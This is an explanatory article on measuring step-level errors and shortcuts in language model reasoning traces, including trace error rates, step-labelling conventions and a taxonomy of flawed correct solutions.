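# Measuring step-level errors and shortcuts in language model reasoning traces

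## What a trace error rate measures

Language models usually write out intermediate steps before answering a maths or science problem. Developers encourage this mainly because it improves the answers. The steps also let readers check how the model reached its answer, and researchers who have checked keep finding solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Marking only the answers misses these errors, so to measure how often such solutions occur, someone has to read the steps, decide which are wrong, and choose what to divide the number of such solutions by.

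### Traces, steps and two ways of training

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), splits a solved problem into the query (everything the model receives), the reasoning trace (the text the model writes before the answer) and the answer. A step is the piece of the trace that a grader (a person, a model or a program) labels.

The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each line as a step and counted the last line, which holds the final answer, as part of the trace. Most later researchers cut the text at blank lines, which can split a long derivation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, cut only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The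 Answer Is Not the Argument*, told the models to number their own steps.

Final answers are much easier to check. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Every answer is an integer, so a program can check it by comparing strings.

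Outcome-based training is easy to run because it uses only the final answer, without checking the steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional method for mathematical reasoning as rewarding the model when its final answer matches the known one. In one version that Uesato and colleagues tried, the model writes 96 solutions to a problem, a program keeps those that end in the right answer, and the model trains on them. Process-based training uses the steps themselves. For instance, the model imitates solutions that people wrote out in full, or earns a reward for each step that a grader approves.

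Either method can use a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from solutions labeled only by whether the answer was right, and it predicts whether a trace ends in the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the steps and scores each step. Developers use these scores to pick the best of many solutions, or as the reward in further training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiply a PRM's probabilities that each step is right to estimate the chance that every step is right. They use "process supervision" to mean the labels that the reward model learns from. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions, so their comparison of process and outcome supervision covers only reward models.

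### A right answer from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues give this example problem: "Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out ..." Their outcome-trained model correctly calculates that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", but still multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

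The final answer, 12, and both multiplications are correct, so a program that checked the arithmetic as well as the answer would still pass this solution. The mistakes are in the words around the numbers. Uesato and colleagues say they "lemon-picked" the example, meaning that they chose it for how bad it looks, but it is easy to see how training could produce it, because the reward depended only on the final answer.

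The model may have found the 12 in some other way, with the sentences having little to do with it. Whether it did is a question of what Lee and Hockenmaier call faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning. Trace error rates measure errors in the written text, not whether the text caused the answer.

A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still correct. Other solutions reach the answer through a shortcut, a step that arrives at a needed result without a valid derivation.

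Stronger models make subtler mistakes of the same kind. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Part of one question was whether a certain quantity in a model of a violin goes up or down when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The model answered "down" and argued for it from the amplitude of a resonance, but the question was about the resonance's frequency. The mute's added mass lowers the frequency too, so the answer was correct.

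### Three rates from the same hundred problems

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gets 80 right. Every solution has five steps. A careful grader reads the 80 solutions and finds exactly one wrong step in each of 16 of them.

| Rate | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace error rate | Right answers with at least one wrong step, by all right answers | 16 / 80 = 20% |
| Share both right and sound | Right answers with no wrong step, by all problems | 64 / 100 = 64% |
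| Per-step error rate among right answers | Wrong steps in right-answer solutions, by all steps in those solutions | 16 / 400 = 4% |

Uesato and colleagues named and defined the trace error rate. They needed such a measure because their outcome-trained and process-trained models got similar shares of answers right but differed in their reasoning steps.

The share of problems with both a right answer and a sound trace equals accuracy times one minus the trace error rate. With 80% accuracy and a 20% trace error rate, that share is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. Any two of these three numbers are enough to calculate the third, but a reader given only the trace error rate can't tell how often the model gets a problem right through sound reasoning.

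The per-step rate is much lower and needs the most care to interpret. One wrong step is enough to spoil a trace, but the trace's four correct steps still count in the denominator. The rate also depends on how the steps are divided and labelled, even when the reasoning is the same. Splitting the same text into ten steps instead of five lowers it from 4% to 2%. Labelling every step from the first mistake onwards as wrong, as Uesato and colleagues did when they prepared training labels for their PRM, can raise it. With five steps per trace and the first mistake at step three, each flawed trace has three wrong steps, and the rate is 48 out of 400, or 12%. The trace error rate is 20% in each case.

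Assuming one wrong step per flawed trace is also a simplification. Solutions in Hard2Verify, a benchmark of advanced competition mathematics on which Wang, Singh and colleagues tested their graders, average about 9.3 steps. Human annotators marked about 3.9 of these as wrong, or about 42% of all steps in the benchmark.

The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected show how much the denominator matters on real data. Of the 237, they judged 130 right and sound, 24 right but with a false step somewhere, and 83 wrong. The trace error rate is therefore 24 out of 154, or 15.6%, and the share both right and sound is 54.9%. Divide the same 24 by all 237 solutions and the result is 10.1%. Count every solution that contains an error, whatever its answer, and it is 107 out of 237, or 45.1%. (Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim, even one that the model later repairs, so these are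 strict figures. They marked only the first false step in each solution, which rules out a per-step rate.)

Some papers report figures over all solutions, which are easy to mistake for trace error rates. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a panel of language models read 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The panel flagged 877 of them, or 46%, but the 1,920 included solutions with wrong answers as well as right ones.

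### Why the rate leaves out wrong answers

The trace error rate leaves out solutions with wrong answers, even though they probably contain most of the bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Anyone with an answer key can filter out those solutions without reading them, but there is no comparably easy way to filter out solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Their example is teaching, where a student needs to see correct steps.

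Yeadon and colleagues calculated the score of a checker that only compares the final answer with the key. It flags the 83 solutions with wrong answers, which are 78% of the 107 that contain an error, but misses the 24 that contain an error and still reach the right answer. It also passes all 130 sound solutions, so its score, the average of 78% and 100%, is 0.888. Eight language models that read the full solutions without the key all scored lower, the best at 0.844. An error rate over all solutions would therefore largely repeat the accuracy measurement. Counting errors only in solutions with right answers removes this overlap.

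Restricting the rate to correctly answered problems makes models harder to compare, because two models get different problems right and the rate depends heavily on difficulty. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, read answers to 100 competition problems by Minerva, Google's mathematics model of the time. They estimated that 8% of its right answers rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The figure was below 5% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 30% on the hardest. Each level had only 20 problems, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found that the rate rose with difficulty, in a later model and across three datasets.

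Suppose the model with 80 right answers improves. It still solves those 80 problems, with the same 16 flawed traces, and now solves ten harder ones, five of them with flawed steps. Its trace error rate rises from 20% to 23% (21 out of 90), while the share of all problems with both a right answer and sound reasoning rises from 64% to 69%. Nothing has changed on the original problems, and five more problems have sound solutions, but a reader who saw only the trace error rate would conclude that the reasoning had got worse. A fair comparison reports both figures, or the trace error rate on the problems that both models solved.

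The error rate also depends on how researchers choose the solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues also had Minerva try each problem 256 times and examined the cases where its most common answer was wrong but a single attempt was right. They judged the reasoning flawed in 30% of those correct attempts, compared with 8% for the model's ordinary answers. With enough attempts, some correct answers will come from flawed reasoning, and a method that searches for any correct answer will include them.

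Errors in the answer key also change which solutions enter the denominator. If the key is wrong, a sound solution is marked wrong and excluded, while a solution that reproduces the key's mistake is included. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They kept 79 questions and used corrected answers for 14 of them. The issue is smaller in GSM8K, where Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of problems contain a breaking error.

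### What "false positive" means

Much of the literature calls a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning a "false positive". Cobbe and colleagues used the term in 2021, when they labelled solutions by their final answers alone and noted that some of those labelled correct would have flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues use it in the same way, as does *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The idea is that the answer check is a test with "correct" as its positive result, which the flawed solution doesn't deserve.

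Lewkowycz and colleagues and Wang, Yang and colleagues both call the trace error rate the "false positive rate". It is the share of solutions with right answers that have flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues use "manual accuracy" for the share of solutions with both a right answer and sound reasoning. In statistics, however, a false positive rate divides by the cases that are truly negative, which here means all the unsound solutions. In the original example those are the 16 flawed solutions with right answers plus the 20 with wrong answers (assuming that each of the 20 has a wrong step), so the rate would be 16 out of 36, or 44%. The statistical name for the 20% figure is the false discovery rate.

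When a grader looks for errors, a positive result means "error found", and a false positive is a sound trace that the grader has flagged. Yeadon and colleagues use "false-positive rate" in this sense. Shao and colleagues use it for the opposite mistake, in which a model declares an invalid proof valid. A high false-positive rate may therefore mean that a grader is too harsh or too lenient, depending on the paper.

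From here on, a flawed correct solution is one that reaches the right answer with at least one wrong or unjustified step. A grader raises a false alarm when it flags a sound trace and misses an error when it passes a flawed one.

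## Deciding what counts as a wrong step

Two graders can both read the same model's work correctly and still report different error rates. They may have graded different texts, divided them into steps differently, or used different definitions of a wrong step.

### Which text to grade

Many current models first write a long stretch of thinking, in which they try ideas and change course, and then write a shorter solution for the user. Researchers can't always get the thinking, because some providers return only a summary of it and some tools return none of it. For example, when Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's Codex tool for *LeanPRM*, they got the model's answers without its reasoning.

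The polished solution is the right text to grade if someone, such as a student, will rely on it. But it may leave out mistakes that the model made and fixed while thinking, so the same model can have a low error rate in its solutions and a high one in its thinking.

Harder problems probably widen this gap, because models revise their work more often on them. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) studied long traces of this kind. The traces averaged about 7 steps and 2.5 words that signal revision, such as "rethink" or "reconsider", on GSM8K's school problems, and about 26 steps and 12 such words on the 2024 AIME.

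Summaries of a model's thinking are the hardest text to interpret. A summary may leave out a mistake the model made or a justification it gave, and a grader who sees only the summary can't tell. The error rate in summaries may therefore differ from the rate in the full thinking. When a study compares one model's summaries with another model's full thinking, a difference in error rates could come from the models, the kinds of text, or both.

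### Where one step ends

How a trace is divided into steps should affect only per-step error rates, but in practice it can also change the trace error rate. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step. In one solution, their model left a blank line before the final answer, and an annotator marked that line as the first wrong step. The solution therefore counted as flawed, although the researchers considered it correct.

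Long steps can hide errors. If a model makes an error and fixes it in the same paragraph, a grader who labels whole paragraphs may mark that paragraph correct, even though a grader who labels each sentence would mark the error.

A trace in Yang and colleagues' paper shows how much error labels can depend on how the trace is divided into steps. The problem concerns a triangle ABC with its corners on a circle. The side AB cuts off an arc of 120 degrees, and C lies on that arc. The model writes that the angle at C is 60 degrees, begins the next paragraph with "Wait, no. Actually, angle ACB is not necessarily 60 degrees", and ends that paragraph by settling on 60 again. The angle is 120 degrees, so the doubt was justified. An annotator labelling each sentence would mark the doubt as correct and the claims before and after it as wrong, while one labelling whole paragraphs would mark two wrong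 steps and leave the doubt unrecorded.

Researchers have tried several ways to control where a trace is divided into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line, using its own correct solutions as examples. This training was meant only to standardize the format. Yang and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines broke up connected thoughts and produced too many steps, so they removed all the line breaks from about 2,000 long traces, had a language model divide the text again by meaning, and trained a new model to write in that form. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues split long proofs into paragraphs and merged neighbouring paragraphs whenever a proof had more than thirty.

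There is a little evidence on how much the choice of step boundaries matters. Yang and colleagues had four PRMs choose among solutions to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, splitting the text into steps once at blank lines and once at words that signal second thoughts. No PRM's score changed by more than one problem. This suggests the choice matters little when people use PRMs to pick solutions, but the test was small and didn't measure error rates.

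### Three definitions of a wrong step

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution. A step is a major mistake if it gives incorrect information, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The second condition covers steps that are true as written but prevent the model from reaching the correct solution. For example, "To the nearest metre, the plank is 3 metres long" is true of a 2.6-metre plank, but the model would have to undo this step if a later one required the exact length.

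The definition covers errors of very different weight. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that had right answers and that annotators had marked as flawed:

- In a problem about bread sales, the model uses 55 crates as the week's sales and 65 as the shortfall. It then swaps the two numbers and gets the right shortfall, 55.
- In a problem about a leaking boat, it writes "for every 10 feet" where it means every foot.
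- In a problem about the price of cookies, the only visible fault is a rounding residue, with 6.00000000000001 in the calculator's output in place of 6.
- In a problem about children in a classroom, it confuses a tenth of the boys with the boys themselves, and repeats itself for a dozen lines.
- The fifth is the solution with the blank line.

Each of the five adds the same amount to the trace error rate, but most readers would worry about the bread and the classroom and hardly notice the rounding.

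Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators three labels. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. The neutral label is for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. Researchers can decide later whether to count neutral steps as right or wrong, or they can report the trace error rate as a range. If 10 of 80 solutions with right answers contain a negative step, and another 6 contain a neutral step but no negative one, the rate is 12.5% when neutral steps count as right and 20% when they count as wrong.

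The word "unreasonable" means this definition can cover steps that are not false. Some later definitions are broader still. Under the labelling instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM that covers several subjects, a step is bad if it is incorrect, hard to verify or off-topic, or if it leads to a dead end. An error rate based on those instructions would partly measure how well a model explains itself. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes a PRM that judges errors separately, first estimating whether a step contains an error and then using that estimate to score how good a move the step is.

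Lee and Hockenmaier sort the definitions in use into four criteria:

- **Groundedness**, which many papers call factuality, is whether a step agrees with the information given. A step that uses the wrong number from the question fails it. Lee and Hockenmaier avoid the word "factuality" because its usual definition leaves out agreement with the question itself.
- **Validity** is whether the step contains no errors, such as a miscalculation or a conclusion that doesn't follow from earlier steps.
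- **Coherence** is whether earlier steps have supplied what this one needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing has explained where the 42 came from, even if a reader could work it out.
- **Utility** is whether the step helps to reach the right answer.

One step can fail several of these at once. A trace error rate needs to count failures of at least the first two as errors. Whether to include coherence is harder to decide, because people disagree about how much a writer has to spell out. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a set of science explanations containing the step "A part of something is present in that something", which one research team labelled necessary and another unnecessary.

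Utility is a poor definition of error, but it is popular because programs can measure it without a human reader. Usually, a model writes several continuations from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. Yang and colleagues object that a model which can correct itself may recover from a wrong step, and the step is then labeled correct. The label also depends on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the steps of 1,000 solutions this way, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions.

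### True steps without a justification

A step can be true and still leave a gap in the argument. This rarely matters much in a word problem, but a proof has no final answer to check, and its value depends entirely on its justifications.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a strict standard. They had a model write proofs in which each sentence came with a line of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They counted the first step that Lean rejected, and every step after it, as wrong, unless a second model decided that only the code was at fault. The most common reason for marking a step as wrong was an "unjustified assumption".

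One of their examples is a proof about 1,985 numbers that have only small prime factors. The proof sorts the numbers into 512 classes and claims that any n of them contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs from the same class. The claim is true because, as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a class, and you can set that pair aside and repeat. The step includes a sketch of this argument. Lean rejected the step's formal version, and the step counted as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected only at the next step.

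Even a mechanical check doesn't settle how much justification a step needs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 30 steps labeled "unjustified assumption", without showing it the label, and it judged 13 correct and justified. They attribute most such cases to sound steps whose Lean code failed for formal reasons.

ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first wrong step of each solution, is more lenient and counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. This difference may have affected test scores. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one grader on their own labels and another, starting from the same model, on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. Their grader did better on four benchmarks but scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. They think the difference in conventions explains most of that gap. In a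 longer training run, the grader increasingly flagged steps before the one people had marked, which is consistent with their explanation, but they haven't checked whether those steps were true but unjustified. ProcessBench's solutions also resemble the ones the other grader trained on, which could explain part of the gap.

Missing steps are also hard to label, because a grader can only label text that is there. One proof in the same collection establishes an inequality, introduces the letter S for a sum, and stops before reaching its conclusion. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count the last step of an unfinished argument as wrong, so a grader following their convention marks the sentence that defines S as the error, even though that sentence is harmless.

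### After the first error

Suppose step 3 of a solution is wrong, and step 4 uses its result without making any new mistake. Graders have to decide whether step 4 is wrong too.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that a step's own correctness is no longer well defined once the step builds on an earlier error. They therefore label prefixes, where a prefix is the solution up to a given step. Let *y*ₜ be 1 if the first *t* steps contain an error, and 0 otherwise. Later steps can't remove an error, so *y*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *y*ₜ. The label for a whole trace of *T* steps is *y*_T, the largest of the prefix labels, so the trace is right only if every step is. The argument assumes reasoning without self-correction, and they treat backtracking separately.

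Uesato and colleagues' training labels are prefix labels in this sense, so they can raise the per-step error rate but not the trace error rate.

Another option is to stop at the first error and leave later steps unlabelled, as Lightman and colleagues did to compare process and outcome supervision fairly. For a correct solution, both methods then give the same information, namely that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. Stopping early also saves annotators' time. These labels are enough to calculate a trace error rate, but not to count the errors in a solution.

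*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if every step has the same chance of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. Under the same assumption, longer traces are much more likely to contain an error. If each step has a 4% chance of error, about 18% of five-step traces contain an error (1 − 0.96⁵), compared with about 64% of 25-step traces (1 − 0.96²⁵). Real errors are not spread so evenly, but a model that writes longer traces still gives graders more chances to find something wrong, even if each step is just as reliable.

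Some researchers label every step separately. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biology laboratory protocols, uses labels that mark only the places where the protocol goes wrong, so an early mistake doesn't make the unchanged steps after it count as wrong. This suits someone who needs to know which lines to change to repair the protocol.

Mixing the two kinds of label can make a comparison misleading. PRMBench, another benchmark, marks only the erroneous steps in its default score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told their graders to mark everything after the first error, so a grader that followed instructions perfectly would have lost points under that score. They therefore scored only whether the grader found the first error.

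*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it. A step is a "native error" if it contains its own miscalculation or faulty inference, and an "accumulation error" if it is valid in itself but has at least one wrong premise. If step 3 contains a miscalculation, step 4 reasons validly from it, and step 5 reasons validly without using either, then step 3 is a native error, step 4 is an accumulation error and step 5 is correct.

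In one method, a language model finds the premises of each step and then checks the step against those premises alone. This reportedly made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate than checking each step against everything before it. The method depends on finding the right premises, because a step can look unjustified if one of them is missing. GPT-4o found about 94% of the premises in GSM8K solutions and about 90% in solutions to harder competition problems.

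### Errors that the model corrects

Prefix labels suit traces that never revise an earlier step. When a model corrects a mistake, a prefix label still marks the correction and everything after it as wrong.

Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for labeling the steps that follow a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is right. The labels can therefore switch from wrong back to right. The original mistake keeps its label, so a count of all traces with a wrong step still includes traces that were later corrected.

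One test of three existing process reward models (PRMs) used two sets of solutions, all with right answers. Solutions in the first set had no wrong steps, while those in the second had wrong steps that the model writing them later corrected. The best PRM judged 98% of the first set and 88% of the second accurately, and the worst judged 79% and 27%. These figures appear to count a self-corrected solution as correct. If any false claim counts as an error, every solution in the second set is flawed, and the PRM that scored 27% was the most accurate on that set.

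They also tested whether labels beyond the first error improve a PRM. When the PRM chose among 64 solutions, labelling every step instead of stopping at the first error raised the share of competition problems solved from 78.0% to 79.2%. Stopping at the first error but adding enough solutions to match the number of labels also gave 79.2%. On the AIME, labelling every step was ahead by one or two problems out of 30. The later labels seem to be useful mainly because they provide more labels per solution.

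The prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has the opposite emphasis. It instructs a language model to search the later reasoning for corrections and to label the current step incorrect if any of them fixes a flaw in that step, even when the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues use the same strict rule for their physics figures.

### One trace under five rules

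The following trace is invented. The problem is: "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its largest possible area?"

1. The length and the width add up to half the perimeter.
2. Half of 20 is 12, so they add up to 12.
3. Wait, half of 20 is 10, so they add up to 10.
4. The area is largest when the rectangle is a square, so both sides are 5.
5. The diagonal of the square is 5√3.
6. The largest area is 5 × 5 = 25.

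The answer is right. Step 2 is false, and step 3 corrects it. Step 4 is true, but the model doesn't prove it. (If the sides are 5 + *d* and 5 − *d*, the area is 25 − *d*², which is largest when *d* is zero.) Step 5 is false, since the diagonal is 5√2, but nothing later uses it.

| What counts as wrong | Steps marked wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every step from the first error onwards (prefix labels) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
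| Each step that makes a false claim, judged alone | 2, 5 | 2 |
| False claims that the model doesn't correct | 5 | 1 |
| False claims and claims without a justification | 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Only errors that affect the answer | none | 0 |

Depending on the rule, the share of wrong steps ranges from zero to 83%. The trace counts as flawed under the first four rules and sound under the last. Without step 5, a grader who forgives corrected errors would also call the trace sound. Without steps 2, 3 and 5, only a grader who demands justifications would find anything wrong.

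The definition of a wrong step can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose a model produces 80 solutions with right answers, and 16 of them contain a false claim. In 6 of the 16, the model corrects every false claim. In 4, the only error is a slip that no later step uses, and in the other 6, the answer depends on an uncorrected error. Of the 64 solutions without a false claim, 8 contain a true but unproved claim. The trace error rate is 20% if every false claim counts, whether graders label steps or prefixes. It is 30% if they also count unproved claims, 12.5% if they forgive corrected errors, and 7.5% if they count only errors that affect the answer.

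### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Prefix labels work well for training a PRM to find where a solution first goes wrong. Annotators mark only the position of the first error in each solution, and they can easily compare their work. The labels work poorly for counting errors, especially if the model often corrects itself.

Anyone who wants to repair a text or count a model's separate mistakes should judge each step on its own. The same rule suits teaching material, where a false sentence can mislead a student even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Accumulation labels help because they separate the step that needs fixing from the steps that will be correct once it is fixed.

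Forgiving corrected errors makes most sense for full thinking text, because trying and dropping ideas is part of solving a hard problem, and catching mistakes is useful. There is less reason to forgive them in a finished solution, because the model could have removed them. Graders also need to check that the correction worked. In the triangle trace, the model wrote "Wait, no" and then returned to the wrong angle.

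For proofs, a grader has to require justifications, because an argument full of true but unsupported claims is not a proof. Graders then disagree about how much detail is enough, so the instructions should specify which results a model may use without proof and who the intended reader is.

If the question is whether the written reasoning supports the conclusion, it makes sense to count only errors that affect the answer. But "affect" needs a careful definition. A trace error rate covers only traces with correct answers, so if an error counts only when it changes the final answer, the rate will be close to zero by construction. A better test is whether the written reasoning relies on the wrong step to reach the answer, as it does in the bread problem, where two mistakes cancel out. An evaluator can check this by using premise links like those of Mukherjee and colleagues to trace the answer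 back through the steps it depends on.

The choice matters most when two models write in different styles. Suppose a process-trained model has learned to imitate tidy human solutions, while an outcome-trained model thinks aloud and corrects itself. A grader who counts every false claim will find more errors in the outcome-trained model's traces, even if the two models' final arguments are equally sound. Researchers can check how much of a difference in error rates comes from writing style by having graders record, for each step they flag, whether the claim is false or only unproved, whether the model later corrects it, and whether the answer depends on it. They can then calculate the trace error rate under each rule from a single round of grading.

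## Deciding what counts as a shortcut

Some wrong steps are slips, such as a misread number or a multiplication error. Others let the model skip the hard part of a problem, and researchers often call these shortcuts. Graders use the word for at least three different things.

### Unexplained steps, unsupported steps and recalled answers

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, which is 2,500. A model could write any of the following:

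- "The first 50 odd numbers add up to 50², which is 2,500." This applies a well-known result, and the model has only left out the proof.
- "1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², so the first 50 odd numbers add up to 50²." The conclusion is true, but three cases don't establish it.
- "The numbers are evenly spaced from 1 to 99, so they average 50, and 50 × 50 = 2,500." This argument is valid, but the model may have remembered the answer from its training data and written the argument afterwards.

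A grader can spot a missing proof, or a conclusion drawn from three cases, by reading the trace. But detecting that the model remembered 2,500 requires an experiment on the model, because the text itself is sound.

Graders can still struggle to tell a missing explanation from missing support. One way to distinguish them is to try to fill the gap using only the earlier steps and the results that the instructions allow. If a line or two of routine work is enough, the model left out an explanation. If the gap needs a new idea, the claim had no support, even if a skilled grader could supply the idea.

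### Six kinds of flawed correct solution

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types. The researchers trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family using outcome-based training. They collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks (680 in total).

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted the list. It compared each solution with a reference solution, reported any errors, and explained how the model that wrote the solution could still have reached the right answer. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions. When a solution had a correct answer but flawed reasoning, they assigned it a type from the draft or chose "Other" and described the problem. The researchers used those descriptions to revise the list. Gemini's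 draft may still have strongly influenced the final types, since the annotators started from its categories.

The examples below come from the researchers' definitions and grading instructions.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero. The solution is *x* = 2, so this does no harm. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | It cancels the two sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. | 22 |
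| Inductive overgeneralization | It sees that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is. | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | It solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827, and writes the correct *x* = 73 on the next line. | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area happens to be. | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | It rounds too early, but the question asks for only one decimal place. | 15 |

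One solution can have several of these faults, so the 131 labels cover fewer than 131 solutions. In one case, the model had to find every pair of functions *f* and *g* that satisfies an equation for all positive integers *n*. After two failed guesses, it tried the right pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without giving a reason (a Miracle Step). It checked the pair only for *n* = 1 (inductive overgeneralization). Then, while arguing that no other pair works, it calculated *f*(*f*(*n*)) as *n*² instead of *n* (outcome irrelevance).

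The guess seems the least serious of these faults. Mathematicians often start by guessing, and checking this pair takes one line, since both sides of the equation equal *n* + 1. But the model never proved that no other pair works, which is the hard part.

The share of shortcuts among the 131 labels depends on which types count. Miracle Steps alone make up 16%. Adding inductive overgeneralization and unverified assumptions, which also involve unproven claims, brings the share to 46%. Adding neglected preconditions brings it to 72%.

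Outcome irrelevance doesn't fit the idea of a shortcut, because the error saves the model no work. Numerical coincidence is a borderline case, since the model often works through an entire wrong method. In one solution, it had to trace a moving point back through six rounds of a three-part transformation. It counted each part as a full round, so it went back only two rounds. The point returns to the same place every second round, so going back two rounds gave the same correct answer as going back six.

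### Testing whether the model already had the answer

The researchers suspected that Miracle Steps happen when a model can recall an answer that it can't derive. To test this, they had the Qwen model give only a final answer to each problem. They collected its top 64 candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the text grows.

The right answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other types of flaw. Across the four benchmarks, the share of problems with the right answer among the candidates ranged from 33% to 73%. Chance can't explain results this high, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

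The researchers considered three explanations other than memory: the problems were easy, the answers were easy to guess, or the model was estimating. The first seems unlikely because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems on a single attempt, even when it could reason. The second seems unlikely because the model did about as well on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions, as on the other benchmarks. To assess the third, the researchers looked at the model's candidate answers. For a problem whose answer is 809, these included 807, 808 and 810, but also 675, 1,012 and 1,350. The researchers took this wide spread as evidence that the model was drawing on knowledge of the problem and not guessing naively.

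They concluded that memorization probably contributes, but they call the link correlational because the other explanations may contribute too. The test compared problems that could differ in many ways, and it didn't change what the model had memorized. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with certain problems in its training data and one without, and count the Miracle Steps in each copy's solutions to those problems.

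The difference of 20 percentage points may also come from only about four problems, if the test used about as many Miracle Steps as the 21 in the taxonomy. The right answer was also among the candidates for 63% of the other flawed solutions, so its presence there doesn't show that a particular solution used it.

### Questions that a weaker model got right only by flawed reasoning

The researchers then tested four stronger models on 32 questions. They chose questions that the Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Each model wrote one solution per question, and human annotators graded the solutions.

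| Model | Released | Right answers | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 (version tested) | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The selection favours questions where flawed reasoning can lead to the right answer, so these figures don't estimate the models' usual error rates. The samples are also small, which makes the 95% confidence intervals wide: about 6% to 31% for GPT-5 and about 30% to 67% for o4-mini.

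The researchers also warn that o4-mini's very terse solutions may have raised its rate, because annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether a missing step was an error or just hadn't been written down.

Some of the faults count as faults only under strict grading. In one question, the points D, E, C and F lie on a line, and none of the four models considered that the points might come in a different order. Many readers would assume the order given. Another question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. GPT-5 simplified an equation in its solution without dealing with the case of a zero denominator. Claude Sonnet 4 took a bigger shortcut. It found one pair by trial, reported that some other attempts had failed, and declared that there were no more pairs.

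All four models are more than a year old. Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from newer models, but they counted every false step, so their count doesn't give a shortcut rate.

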